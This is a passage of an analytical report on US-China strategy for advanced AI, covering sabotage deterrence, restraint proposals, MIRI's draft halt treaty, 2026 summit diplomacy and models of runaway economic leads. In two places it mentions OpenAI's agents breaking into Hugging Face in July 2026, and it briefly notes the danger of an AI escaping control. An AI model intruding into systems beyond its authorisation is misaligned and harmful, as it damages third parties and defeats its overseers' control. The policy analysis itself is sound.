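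Fearon expects countermeasures to defeat such a plan, and Patell and Guest stress the many demanding technical conditions the attacker would have to meet. But the weaker side could put its forces on higher alert or let computers decide when to launch before it knows whether the plan would work, especially if it was losing ground. The Soviet "dead hand" system, which Rendall and colleagues cite, is a precedent for automating launch decisions.

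The stability of a duopoly depends largely on whether the trailing power can still retaliate. If China's nuclear forces remained secure, China could fall far behind in AI and still be a pole, because the United States could not threaten its survival. China would then have less reason to sabotage American AI projects, though an AI that escaped control would still be a danger. If AI enabled the United States to disarm China, the duopoly would become temporary, and China, as a declining power, would have a reason to attack while it still could.

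Technical guarantees might help with the second case. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes using controls built into AI hardware to assure other states that a country's AI development will not undermine their nuclear deterrents. Such a guarantee would hold even if the overall balance of power shifted. China might then tolerate an American lead in medicine or manufacturing, though it would not tolerate one in submarine detection. The hard part would be preventing a general-purpose AI from learning the forbidden skills.

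### Restraint and resilience instead

Mazarr proposes an alternative to MAIM that he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and the United States would show restraint in using its new capabilities. It would also improve its intelligence on foreign AI and keep investing enough to avoid falling decisively behind. Most importantly, it would make society harder to harm by protecting infrastructure, strengthening cybersecurity and preparing people and institutions for disruption.

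Part of that resilience would come from hiding, dispersing and fortifying AI infrastructure. Mazarr wants an attack on American AI to look futile. Hendrycks and Khoja advise nearly the opposite: they want projects to remain visible and vulnerable, and treat heavy fortification as a sign of hostile intent. Each government would therefore need to know which doctrine the other followed, because rivals could interpret the same reinforced data centre as either reassuring or alarming.

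RAND has published a similar proposal. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States prepare to avoid disaster however advanced AI arrives, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. They recommend sturdier AI infrastructure and defences against a rival's AI-enabled forces. Mueller also wrote the earlier RAND critique of MAIM with Mazarr and Rehman, so the two proposals are not fully independent.

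Mazarr's strategy fits his expectation of gradual change. He thinks the more likely dangers are separate incidents, such as a terrorist group making a pathogen or a model causing harm on its own. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 is an example of the second. Attacking a rival's data centres would do little to address either danger.

Promises of restraint are weakest in the sudden transition that Mazarr considers unlikely. Patell and Guest give two reasons. First, a state's good behaviour while others can still resist it is weak evidence of how it would behave once they could not. Second, governments change, so a sincere promise from one president may not bind the next. An aggressive state could also make the same promise, wait until it was dominant and then break it. Its reputation would suffer, but that might matter little to it compared with lasting dominance.

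A more useful promise would remove the leader's option to attack. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee, a step that would make it difficult or impossible for the leader to threaten its rivals' survival. They admit that the most effective measures depend on speculative technology, but a rival may not need complete reassurance. If Chinese leaders saw a 50 percent chance that AI can bring a decisive advantage, a 50 percent chance that the United States would get that advantage if it exists, and a 40 percent chance that the United States would then use it to destroy their state, the combined risk would be 10 percent. If American restraint halved the last estimate, the total would fall to 5 percent, and that reduction might be enough to prevent a war. The promise might also need to last only until China caught up.

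### Three months from automation

Suppose Chinese intelligence concludes that an American company is three months from automating its research. That conclusion may be wrong, and nobody knows how quickly automation would give the United States a decisive lead.

Under MAIM, China would first warn Washington, perhaps through the AI-incident channel announced in September 2026, and demand an inspection. Inspectors would have to distinguish imminent automation from the AI assistance that programmers already use. If Washington refused, China might corrupt training runs, then attack the company's networks openly and finally threaten its data centres with missiles. China would have nine months to take these steps if superintelligence followed six months after automation, but only the original three months if it followed within days. In the second case, the company could avoid the later attacks by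 hurrying.

A short deadline would also change how governments make decisions. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on exercises about how the US government might respond to artificial general intelligence. Participants who thought that the first state to have it would gain a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive responses, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. Officials might discover during those procedures that their intelligence reports were wrong.

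Under Resilient Equilibrium, China would already have promised not to attack. Its leaders would check the report, speed up their own research and secure their networks and nuclear command. If Mazarr is right that new discoveries take years to become usable weapons, waiting would do them little harm. If he is wrong, they could lose their independence, and that fear might lead them to break the promise within weeks. Under Abecassis's earlier red line, the confrontation would have come years before, over the chips and data centres that made automation possible.

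Suppose, for example, that American dominance would mean a loss of 100 for China, and that the risk of war gives any attack an expected loss of 20. China thinks the intelligence report has a 60 percent chance of being right and that automation, if it is coming, has a 50 percent chance of producing dominance. Waiting then has an expected loss of 30. An attack with a 50 percent chance of stopping the project has an expected loss of 20 plus half of 30, or 35, so China should wait. If the chance of success were 90 percent, the expected loss from attacking would be 23, and China should attack.

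*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that states could make a sabotage regime more stable by improving their ability to observe and disrupt each other's projects. In this example, better sabotage gives the United States more reason to stop but also gives China more reason to attack. The outcome depends on whether the United States can prove within three months that it has stopped. If credible American restraint also halved the chance of dominance, China would lose 15 by waiting and 21.5 by launching even the more reliable attack, so it would do better to wait.

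## Proposals for the United States and China to govern advanced AI jointly

The United States and China could try to govern advanced AI together instead of threatening each other's projects. This would be a condominium, or joint rule by two powers over a matter that also affects everyone else. Britain and France ruled the New Hebrides, now Vanuatu, as a condominium from 1906 to 1980, with two police forces and two legal systems, while the islanders had little say. A condominium over AI could operate at any of four levels, each requiring the two states to verify more than the one before.

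| Degree | What the two states do | What they must check | Nuclear precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline | Warn each other of serious incidents | Very little | The Moscow–Washington hotline of 1963 |
| Shared minimum rules | Observe the same basic rules, such as keeping humans in charge of weapons | Each other's conduct | The Biden–Xi understanding of 2024 that humans decide on nuclear use |
| Joint limits on development | Cap or halt work on more capable systems at home | Each other's chips, training runs and research | SALT I, which froze the number of ballistic missile launchers in 1972 |
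| Joint enforcement on third countries | Impose limits on everyone else | Chips and research worldwide | Controls on exports of nuclear material |

Only joint enforcement is a full condominium, because the other three bind just the United States and China. But governments that have never warned each other about an accident are unlikely to start cooperating by jointly enforcing rules on other countries.

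### MIRI's draft agreement

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI drafted a treaty that goes as far as joint enforcement. It would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, until researchers had solved the alignment problem. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10 percent chance of human extinction unacceptable, and admit that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

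They include third countries because the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years if the United States and China paused together and ignored everyone else, just as Chinese companies would soon catch up if only the American ones paused.

An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its initial members. It could make new decisions only by consensus. Each member could also veto decisions of the Coalition Technical Body, a staff of specialists who would track chips, adjust thresholds and classify research. In an emergency, the head of that body could tighten the limits immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. The Council could later admit other powerful states, each of which would also have a veto.

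Training limits depend on the number of operations used to produce a model. States would have to prevent any training run above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval, and smaller ones would be free of oversight. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models that exceeded the 10²⁴ ceiling. People could keep using those models but could give them no more than 10²³ operations of further training.

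The draft also restricts research, because better methods produce more capable models from the same amount of computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued for three years while the Council was deadlocked, a permitted run could produce a model that would take 27 times as much computation today. The veto would protect each government from unwelcome changes, but it would let permitted models become more capable whenever the two could not agree to tighten the limits. States would therefore have to stop work on more efficient training, on training spread across small, scattered clusters and on better AI chips. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue.

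### How members would check each other, and what outsiders would lose

The agreement would let each country check whether the other was complying. Within 120 days, every member would have to place any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, in a facility open to inspection. Companies could keep their data centres. Inspectors, cameras and power meters would help show whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones, and inspectors could rerun a declared job to check whether the operator had described it truthfully. Both countries would also keep spying, interview researchers and encourage whistleblowers. Military data centres could have less intrusive checks, which Scher and colleagues concede might make the agreement look unfair.

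The limit is 16 chips because, at a realistic but optimistic efficiency, 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to reach the banned level of 10²⁴. At the same efficiency, a data centre with 100,000 H100s would reach that level in under three hours, so occasional visits would be useless there. Inspectors would need to be present all the time or keep the chips switched off. Scher and colleagues hope that controls built into the chips will eventually allow remote checks, but think the controls may take two to five years to develop.

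Access to hardware would be a main incentive to join. Members could buy AI chips from one another almost freely, but they would need the Council's consent to buy chipmaking machines, because a state that built factories and then withdrew could supply itself with chips for years. Non-members could normally buy neither. They would need permission to import even ordinary processors made with 28-nanometre or more advanced methods, which include the main chips in nearly all modern phones. They could still rent monitored AI chips in member states, though the coalition might stop that too.

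If a country pursued superintelligence anyway, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to disrupting the project. This resembles Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, except that a coalition would make the threat under rules written in advance.

Taiwan poses a special difficulty because it has chip factories and China claims the island. Scher and colleagues point to a nuclear precedent. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but considers itself bound by its principles, and it accepts international inspections through an arrangement with the United States.

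### A joint laboratory or narrow arms control

In a joint laboratory, the two states would build advanced AI together instead of halting its development. They would pool chips and researchers, so neither would need to fear a secret breakthrough by the other, and both could have the medical and economic benefits that a halt postpones. They would still have to limit AI development outside the laboratory, because otherwise each could run a second project at home. Either state could also copy the finished model and leave. Scher and colleagues reject a joint project for now because they think nobody yet knows how to make superintelligence safe, but they suggest a globally monitored project as one condition for eventually lifting the halt.

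Narrow arms control would prohibit particular weapons or uses of AI without restricting general development. Its main attraction is that states can choose limits they can verify. The 1963 test ban exempted underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect, and a 1974 treaty capped them at 150 kilotons. With AI, a narrow rule may be harder to verify than a broad one. Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre, but satellites cannot show whether an officer weighed a machine's recommendation or simply approved it.

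### What the two governments agreed in 2026

AI returned to the two countries' agenda in May, when Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing and agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on it. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) attributes this account to the Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun, who also said that the two countries needed to promote the development of AI and improve its governance. Liu (2026), of the Council on Foreign Relations, compared the two governments' accounts of the summit and found that the US government publicized deals while the Chinese government publicized a doctrine, and that they meant different things by the stability both claimed to have achieved.

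Trade negotiators took over most of the AI agenda, according to reporting cited in a Fudan University analysis. Diplomats and science officials had played a larger role in an earlier round of talks, which followed the 2023 summit between Xi and Joe Biden. Trade teams meet more often, which helps, but a dispute over tariffs or chips can now more easily interrupt talks on safety.

The first U.S.-China AI talks under Trump took place in September, while he was publicly rejecting guardrails, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. After Xi visited Washington later that month, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents"; "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. Both governments confirmed the channel and promised faster work on military crisis communications,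 according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). According to China's account, Xi also told Trump that the two sides could jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, as Stan (2026) reported in *‘Always under human control’*.

Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other. The channel could still be valuable. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese company's network, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Washington could tell Beijing within the hour that nobody had ordered an attack, although Beijing might not believe it.

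On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations that the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. Six days later, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips.

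### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for more coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and to ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper that cited the Xinhua news agency.

Bessent gave a more specific account on CNBC the next day. He said the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Later in the interview he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

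These versions would restrict the two armed forces very differently. If humans had to be involved in every military decision, a person would have to take part each time a drone's software chose a target. If the rule covered only the launch of a major operation, a commander could approve the operation and then let machines pick the targets. The Czech news report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, from Centrum.cz, raises the same question and notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions no specific limits on military systems. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, the agreement does not appear in any written statement released after the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has publicly explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor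 compliance.

Even the broadest version would extend the understanding Biden and Xi reached in November 2024 that humans must keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version also covers conventional operations, where armed forces have more use for speed. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI precisely to make decisions faster than its adversaries. He also warned that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's advice unless the limits are clear.

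On 20 November, Trump told reporters, "We're going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us," but he gave no details of what they would contain or when negotiations would begin, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). At the same press conference, he said, "Whoever wins SI wins," and described the United States and China as the only leading players, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

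Trump also opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, according to VOA. This can be reconciled with agreeing on guardrails with Xi alone, because those would give only China a say over American developers, while global rules would give many governments one. The two governments seem closer to each other than to MIRI on slowing AI development. Guo's statement in May put promoting AI alongside governing it, and Xi's remarks in Shenzhen, as Xinhua reported them, called for human control but not for slower progress.

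By late November the two states had agreed on a hotline and perhaps on one minimum rule. Both governments confirm the hotline, though on 10 November Bessent still described it as something they had agreed to establish. Bessent is the only source for the rule about military decisions. Xi's more general remark is compatible with it but does not confirm it. An exchange of testing practices could lead to further minimum rules. The two states had announced no joint limits on AI development and no plan to enforce limits on others. The existing limits were one-sided, since American chip controls restrict what China can build.

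A fourth meeting between Trump and Xi is due in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. AsiaOne expects tariffs and the future of the trade truce to be on the agenda.

### The states left out

Under MIRI's draft, a French university that wanted to train a model with 10²³ operations would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector, unless it had an exemption. France would have no equivalent right to approve training in the United States or China. Scher and colleagues reply that the arrangement reflects who leads in AI and that an agreement with fewer vetoes is easier to adapt. They also expect other governments to join once they understand the danger, since a disaster would harm them too. The danger gives France a good reason to want a halt, but it is a weaker reason to accept having no vote on how the halt works.

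The diplomacy of 2026 gives excluded states some reason to worry. *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (Patrick, 2026) reported that Washington had hollowed out the G20 summit's agenda. China has more to lose from neglecting other countries. In July it formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mainly in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). It would put those relationships at risk if it joined Washington in denying chips to any partner that refused to sign.

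Two states that police everyone else's AI could also use safety as a pretext for holding back competitors. MIRI's draft poses a milder version of the danger in Wagner's model, where an enforceable treaty lets two states divide up a third. Under the draft, American and Chinese companies could keep running models they trained before the ban, while a newcomer could not train anything comparable. The Council could also cap the world's production of AI chips and refuse chip-making machines to a member it distrusted.

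In the draft's defence, a halt would hold back the leaders most, because they are closest to building the next generation of models. Newcomers could also keep using the open-weight models already released. Scher and colleagues argue that the likely alternative is worse, since without an agreement perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence. But they are comparing a halt with an unrestrained race, and excluded states may prefer a different halt, one that guarantees every member a share of the world's computing power.

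### Cheating

Either state might hide chips and use them to train a forbidden model. If China secretly ran 1 percent of its estimated 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents together, it could reach the draft's training limit in less than two days. China would have a similar worry about the United States, which has many more chips to hide.

A training run could cross the limit without producing superintelligence, however, and Scher and colleagues set the limit low partly to leave a margin. At the same efficiency, the hidden chips would need almost five years for a run a thousand times larger. A cheater would probably have to hide far more chips, which satellites and power records could reveal, or make secret advances in training methods, which would require skilled researchers. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find data centres with around 10,000 H100-equivalents. They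 are unsure about those with 1,000, and the hidden stock in this example would contain 6,600.

The draft is weaker against an open breach. A government that expelled the inspectors could immediately resume training with the chips it already had, and other members might have little time to stop it. If members had dismantled all AI chips and the factories that make them, a breach could take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using existing AI, which means members give up less by joining.

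### Two leaders and a shifting balance

In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Trump has two years left in office, and the Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. Guo Shan of Hutong Research, quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, thinks Trump is now less able to deliver what he promised. Another analyst in the article says Beijing also sees Trump as a check on officials who want a harder line towards China. If so, his successor might change US policy towards China as well as its tone.

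Working groups can make cooperation less dependent on the two leaders. CBS News reports that analysts think the groups set up in September could help keep disputes from escalating. A hotline needs little goodwill to survive, because each government wants to hear about an accident even from a rival. A limit on AI training would need much more protection from politics. A formal treaty would be harder to reverse suddenly, but it would need a two-thirds vote in the US Senate, and a later president could still withdraw, as Trump did in 2019 from the treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles.

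A large shift in power could destroy an agreement even if both governments kept their promises. A hotline or a rule about military decisions would not solve the commitment problem that makes a declining state attack, because neither stops one side from pulling ahead. A joint limit on training would reduce the problem by slowing the shift. But such a limit is hardest to negotiate when one side already leads, since the leader has more to give up. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their plan.

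The US administration has shown no willingness to give up the American lead in AI. Bessent said in November that American developers needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade scholar quoted by Global Times, thinks Washington wants to manage the risks jointly while retaining its technological advantage. China can accept a hotline on those terms because it would give up almost nothing, but it would have much less reason to accept a lasting limit that kept it in second place.

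## Forces that turn a small lead into dominance

The risk to China of accepting second place in AI depends on whether a small lead stays small. Several forces could widen that lead. Some act on companies and others on states, so a force that helps one company dominate its competitors may do little for that company's country.

### The same lag when progress is faster

A lag of a few months matters more when progress is faster. With a four-month lag, the leader is 1.26 times as capable as the follower if capability doubles every year, and 16 times as capable if it doubles every month. To keep the ratio at 1.26 with monthly doubling, the follower would have to cut its lag to about ten days.

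This effect applies to both companies and states, and it is reversible. If progress slowed to one doubling a year, a four-month lag would again put the leader ahead by a factor of 1.26. The leader would therefore have to use the fast period to gain something more lasting, such as a much larger economy or a military advantage. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of AI 2027, thinks a few months could be enough. If technology advanced at 100 times its normal speed, a six-month lead would equal 50 years of ordinary progress, and an army with weapons 50 years newer than its opponent's would probably win.

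However, the lag may change. New data centres take a year or more to build, which would slow a follower even if its researchers were very good. But a follower with capable AI might copy new methods faster than people can today.

### How one country could outgrow the rest

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether a country with a lead in AI could become economically dominant without attacking other countries. Economies that all grow at the same constant rate keep the same relative sizes, but Davidson thinks larger economies might grow faster than smaller ones after artificial general intelligence (AGI).

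Today a country can invest its output in more machines, but not directly in more workers. If AI could do the workers' jobs, the country could also invest in more AI workers, which would produce still more output and better technology. Research tends to get harder as researchers use up the easier ideas. But Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, calculate that growth would still accelerate if doubling the stock of machines and AI workers, with technology held fixed, raised output by more than about 60 percent.

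One estimate puts the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, because regulation or shortages of land and energy could prevent it. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much.

In his illustration, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its output. If Y₀ is its starting output and k is a constant, its output after t years is:

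Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

It follows that if the leader starts r times as large as the follower and grows M-fold, it will be this many times as large:

1 + M(r − 1)

A 2:1 lead becomes 11:1 once the leader has grown tenfold. Even a 10 percent lead becomes 2:1 after tenfold growth and 11:1 after hundredfold. The lead widens more slowly if growth depends less on size. If the growth rate rose only with the square root of output, a 2:1 lead would become about 5:1 after tenfold growth. Davidson's equation cannot hold indefinitely, because it predicts infinite output at a finite date.

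### Trade and copying

Countries that trade freely benefit from one another's growth. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if it stopped trading while other countries continued to trade with one another, they would outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest.

Davidson thinks the United States could reach about 70 percent of world output if its share rose as Britain's did during the Industrial Revolution, when it grew eightfold. An eightfold increase in the ratio of American output to everyone else's would raise the US share from 25 percent to 73 percent, although the share itself cannot rise eightfold. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

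Even a dominant economy would depend on imports such as chipmaking machines. In Davidson's example, a sudden end to trade cuts output everywhere to a third of its previous level, but the leader keeps its share of world output, and an economy that doubled every year would recover in about 19 months. The leader could instead decouple gradually, or demand better terms by threatening to stop trading.

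Davidson finds the objection that followers can copy the leader most convincing. A leader has to discover new technologies, but followers can buy its products and study them. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would have a strong incentive to sell their services abroad. If several of them competed for German customers, German factories could build the new robots and German companies might keep much of the profit. To prevent this, the US government would have to block sales that made Americans richer.

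Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading AI country could outgrow the rest, but only through a "concerted and well-coordinated effort" to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely case is a bloc of the United States and its allies trying to leave authoritarian states behind. A small group that had seized power in a coup might also try.

Kokotajlo thinks the leader could win without such an effort. If the leader alone had superintelligence, foreign engineers would need months to take apart and copy a new robot, and by then it would be obsolete. Secrets would also stop leaking once AIs did the research, because few people would know them and no human spy could join the team.

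Davidson replied that followers would have AI too, which could speed up copying as much as invention. He also expects products and publications to spread more technology than spies do. So they mainly disagree about how good the followers' AI would be during the few months that mattered. A leader could stay ahead much more easily if it kept its newest models for itself, because selling them abroad would help others copy its inventions.

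Davidson also argues that a leading country could increase its lead or make it permanent by taking resources that nobody yet controls, especially in space. Only about a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth, so a country that captured much of the rest could far outproduce every economy on the planet. It is unclear whether a country with 60 percent of world output could take 90 percent of these resources or only 60 percent. Even 60 percent could make its lead permanent, though not larger. Without such resources, a leader might eventually run out of new technologies to discover, and the others would catch up.

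A much larger economy would not by itself let one pole dominate others that have secure nuclear forces. The American economy is roughly 15 times the size of Russia's, but the United States cannot dictate terms to Russia.

### Whether one company could do it

Davidson thinks a single company is less likely than a country to outgrow the world, but still finds the idea "strikingly plausible". The company would first need a monopoly on frontier AI. It would then have to acquire more than half of the world's physical capital, such as factories and machines, before competitors caught up.

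The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of physical capital. A company that started with $1 trillion would have to double its capital nine times to pass that total, or once a month if its monopoly lasted nine months. Davidson estimated that physical capital would initially take about a year to double after AGI, so the company would need almost nine years. He later decided that the calculation should start after AI had greatly improved its own software, when machines might build more machines much faster, and he then found the company's success more plausible.

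A company might also find it easier than a country to refuse sales that would help its competitors. But its government would have strong security reasons to intervene before the company controlled so much industry.

### When an early lead becomes durable

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a study for RAND, Sytsma (2026) models the conditions under which an early lead in AGI would last. A decisive economic advantage exists when a lead reinforces itself until the follower can no longer restore the balance. Unlike Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, it does not imply that the leader can dominate others by force.

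The model compares two blocs by the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have. Better AI encourages wider use, and wider use provides experience that improves the AI. Meanwhile, the follower copies technology and adopts AI more widely itself, which tends to close the gaps. If hardware is plentiful and AI does not directly accelerate its own improvement, the lead grows when:

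β × ρ > c₁ × c₂

Here β measures how much wider use improves the technology, and ρ measures how much better technology widens its use. The gaps in technology and use would close on their own at rates c₁ and c₂. If both rates are 0.2 a year, the right-hand side is 0.04. The lead fades if β and ρ are each 0.1, because their product is 0.01, but grows if each is 0.9.

A hardware shortage slows the leader at first but can later protect its lead. The leader can spend its higher income on more chips, use them to run and improve its AI, and then earn still more. In an extreme case, if the leader earns 100 times as much as the follower and invests a tenth of its income in hardware, it spends as much on hardware in one year as the follower earns in ten.

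Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with head starts of 3 to 24 months and randomly chosen values for most other factors. The lead faded in about a fifth of the simulations. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. In the rest, the gap was growing, but the leader was on average only about 30 percent richer after 20 years.

Longer head starts hardly changed how often the lead faded, but they made extreme gaps more common. When investment responded quickly, the share of simulations with a 100-fold gap rose from 46 percent with a three-month head start to 62 percent with a two-year one. Of the extreme gaps, 96 percent occurred in simulations where better AI directly sped up further improvement.

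These percentages depend heavily on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not forecasts. The range for technological feedback made AI self-reinforcing in more than 60 percent of the simulations by assumption. Sytsma also had no historical data for β and ρ and let each vary between 0 and 1. In about 65 percent of random draws, their product exceeds the largest value the ranges allow for c₁ × c₂. The model therefore favours divergence even without self-improving AI.

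The simulations are more useful for comparing responses. In one test, the follower acted after the leader's income had reached five times its own. Strong measures to restrict the leader's technology and hardware prevented a 100-fold gap in 93 percent of cases without self-reinforcing AI, but in only 12 percent of cases with it. A follower that waited for clear proof that the lead was accelerating could therefore act too late to stop it.

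Sytsma's results concern states and blocs, but companies can also learn from wider use and reinvest their income. However, a company that falls behind can go bankrupt or sell itself to a competitor, whereas a state usually continues to exist.

### AI that speeds up AI research

The danger of a runaway lead depends especially on how much AI speeds up its own development. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, examine when progress could keep accelerating without more human researchers or chips. Better algorithms produce more capable AI, which can then help find still better algorithms. The process sustains its own acceleration if:

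a + b × c > 1

The term *a* is the percentage change in the pace of algorithmic improvement when existing algorithms become 1 percent better, leaving aside any help from better AI. It is usually below 1, because further improvements get harder to find. The term *b* is the percentage change in that pace when AI becomes 1 percent more capable, and *c* is the percentage change in AI capability when algorithms become 1 percent better.

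With a = 0.5, b = 0.8 and c = 0.5, the total is 0.9 and progress slows without more people or chips. If AI becomes more useful to researchers and b rises to 1.2, the total is 1.1 and progress accelerates. But even AI that could do all the work of human researchers might not push the total above 1, because a shortage of good data or of chips for experiments could still hold research back.

Using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated that each additional point would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive for acceleration to sustain itself. Based on reports of how much AI helps engineers, they put the actual gain since the launch of coding agents at about 9 percent per point. Over ten points, gains of 9 percent would make research 2.4 times as productive, compared with 4 times for gains of 15 percent.

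The feedback therefore seems too weak at present, but it has been getting stronger. Surveys and benchmarks suggest that AI is increasingly useful for discovering better algorithms. But past progress in algorithms depended on growing computing power, and shortages of electricity or capital could limit that growth. The estimate is also very uncertain because outsiders lack data on what happens inside AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues ask the companies to publish measures such as the share of technical advances produced by AI.

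Faster AI research might not bring an equally large gain in power. AI could become much better at optimising AI research benchmarks without becoming much better at other economically valuable work. A developer might then lead by a wide margin on those benchmarks but only slightly in the wider economy.

Faster research does not necessarily widen the gap between developers. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) describes the feedback between AI improvements and research using a reproduction number like those used for epidemics. The number compares how much each improvement helps later research with how quickly research gets harder. Improvements compound if it is above 1 and have diminishing effects if it is below 1. Burtsev also considers several developers who benefit from one another's improvements. The table applies his equations to two otherwise identical developers,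 ignoring delays.

| Feedback from a developer's own improvements | Feedback from the other's improvements | AI research overall | A small gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0 | Improvements lose force | Shrinks |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | Improvements compound | Shrinks |
| 1.2 | 0.4 | Improvements compound | Shrinks |
| 1.2 | 0 | Improvements compound | Grows |

With feedback of 0.7 from their own work and 0.4 from each other's, the two developers can sustain the acceleration only together. The gap between them still shrinks because the one behind benefits from the leader's work. In this example, the gap grows only when feedback from a developer's own work exceeds feedback from the other's by more than 1. Secrecy could therefore matter as much as the strength of the feedback.

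The time needed to develop a new model also limits how fast the advantage can grow. If the reproduction number is 2 and an improvement takes six months to reach the next model, a small advantage cannot double in less than six months, however many chips the developer has. Burtsev adds that the acceleration may end as research gets harder. A burst of progress could therefore put one developer far ahead but end before that developer becomes dominant.

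This feedback strengthens companies first, because they do most of the research. It also strengthens the country where they work if their improvements reach other developers there sooner than developers abroad. An American company could therefore pull away from its American competitors without doing much to widen the gap between those competitors and China.

### Revenue and economies of scale

Economies of scale mainly affect companies. A developer pays to train a model once, however many customers it has. If training costs $10 billion, that comes to $100 per customer for a company with 100 million customers but $10 for a company with a billion. The larger company can charge less or spend more on computing power for its next model, and either may attract more customers. This is a commercial version of the hardware loop in Sytsma's model.

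Rising costs could also reduce the number of companies at the frontier. Suppose the industry earns $100 billion a year after paying to run its models, and each developer has to spend $20 billion a year to stay at the frontier. At most five can break even. If the cost rises to $40 billion while the industry's earnings rise to $150 billion, at most three can. The industry can therefore support fewer companies when the cost of staying at the frontier grows faster than its earnings, and may be able to support new ones when earnings grow faster.

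A company can keep competing at a loss if investors expect it to recover the money later or if its other businesses fund its AI, as advertising can at Google and Meta. Large companies also cannot count on keeping their customers, because many of those customers can switch quickly to a better model, and the leading model changes often.

Economies of scale are less likely to eliminate a state than a company. Beijing could support a developer that never made a profit for years for security reasons. A government's ability to do this still depends on its economy, so a growing gap in national income would eventually matter too.

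### Exclusion, mergers and nationalisation

Leading companies and states can also widen their lead deliberately by withholding models, chips or knowledge. In Sytsma's model, this would make the technology gap close more slowly. Suppose that β and ρ are each 0.15 and that both gaps close at a rate of 0.2. The lead fades because the product of β and ρ (0.0225) is less than the product of the two closing rates (0.04). If withholding halves the closing rate for technology, the second product falls to 0.02 and the same lead starts to grow.

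Export controls are the main way states turn a small lead into dominance. Davidson notes that a company with a temporary lead might instead buy up most of the available computing power, lobby for rules that favour it or even sabotage its competitors.

Members of a bloc that excluded others might also worry about being excluded later themselves. If 51 of 100 equal partners left the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson doubts that this risk would deter a bloc united by an ideology. A single country has even less to fear, because its government can stop part of the economy from breaking away.

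A merger can create a lead without any new invention. If two of five equal companies merge, the new company is twice the size of each remaining competitor. If each company's growth rate were proportional to its size, as in Davidson's example, the merged company would be 11 times the size of each competitor once it had grown tenfold. The effect on states is less certain than the effect on companies, because the loss of competition might outweigh the gain from pooling chips. Competition authorities could also block the merger.

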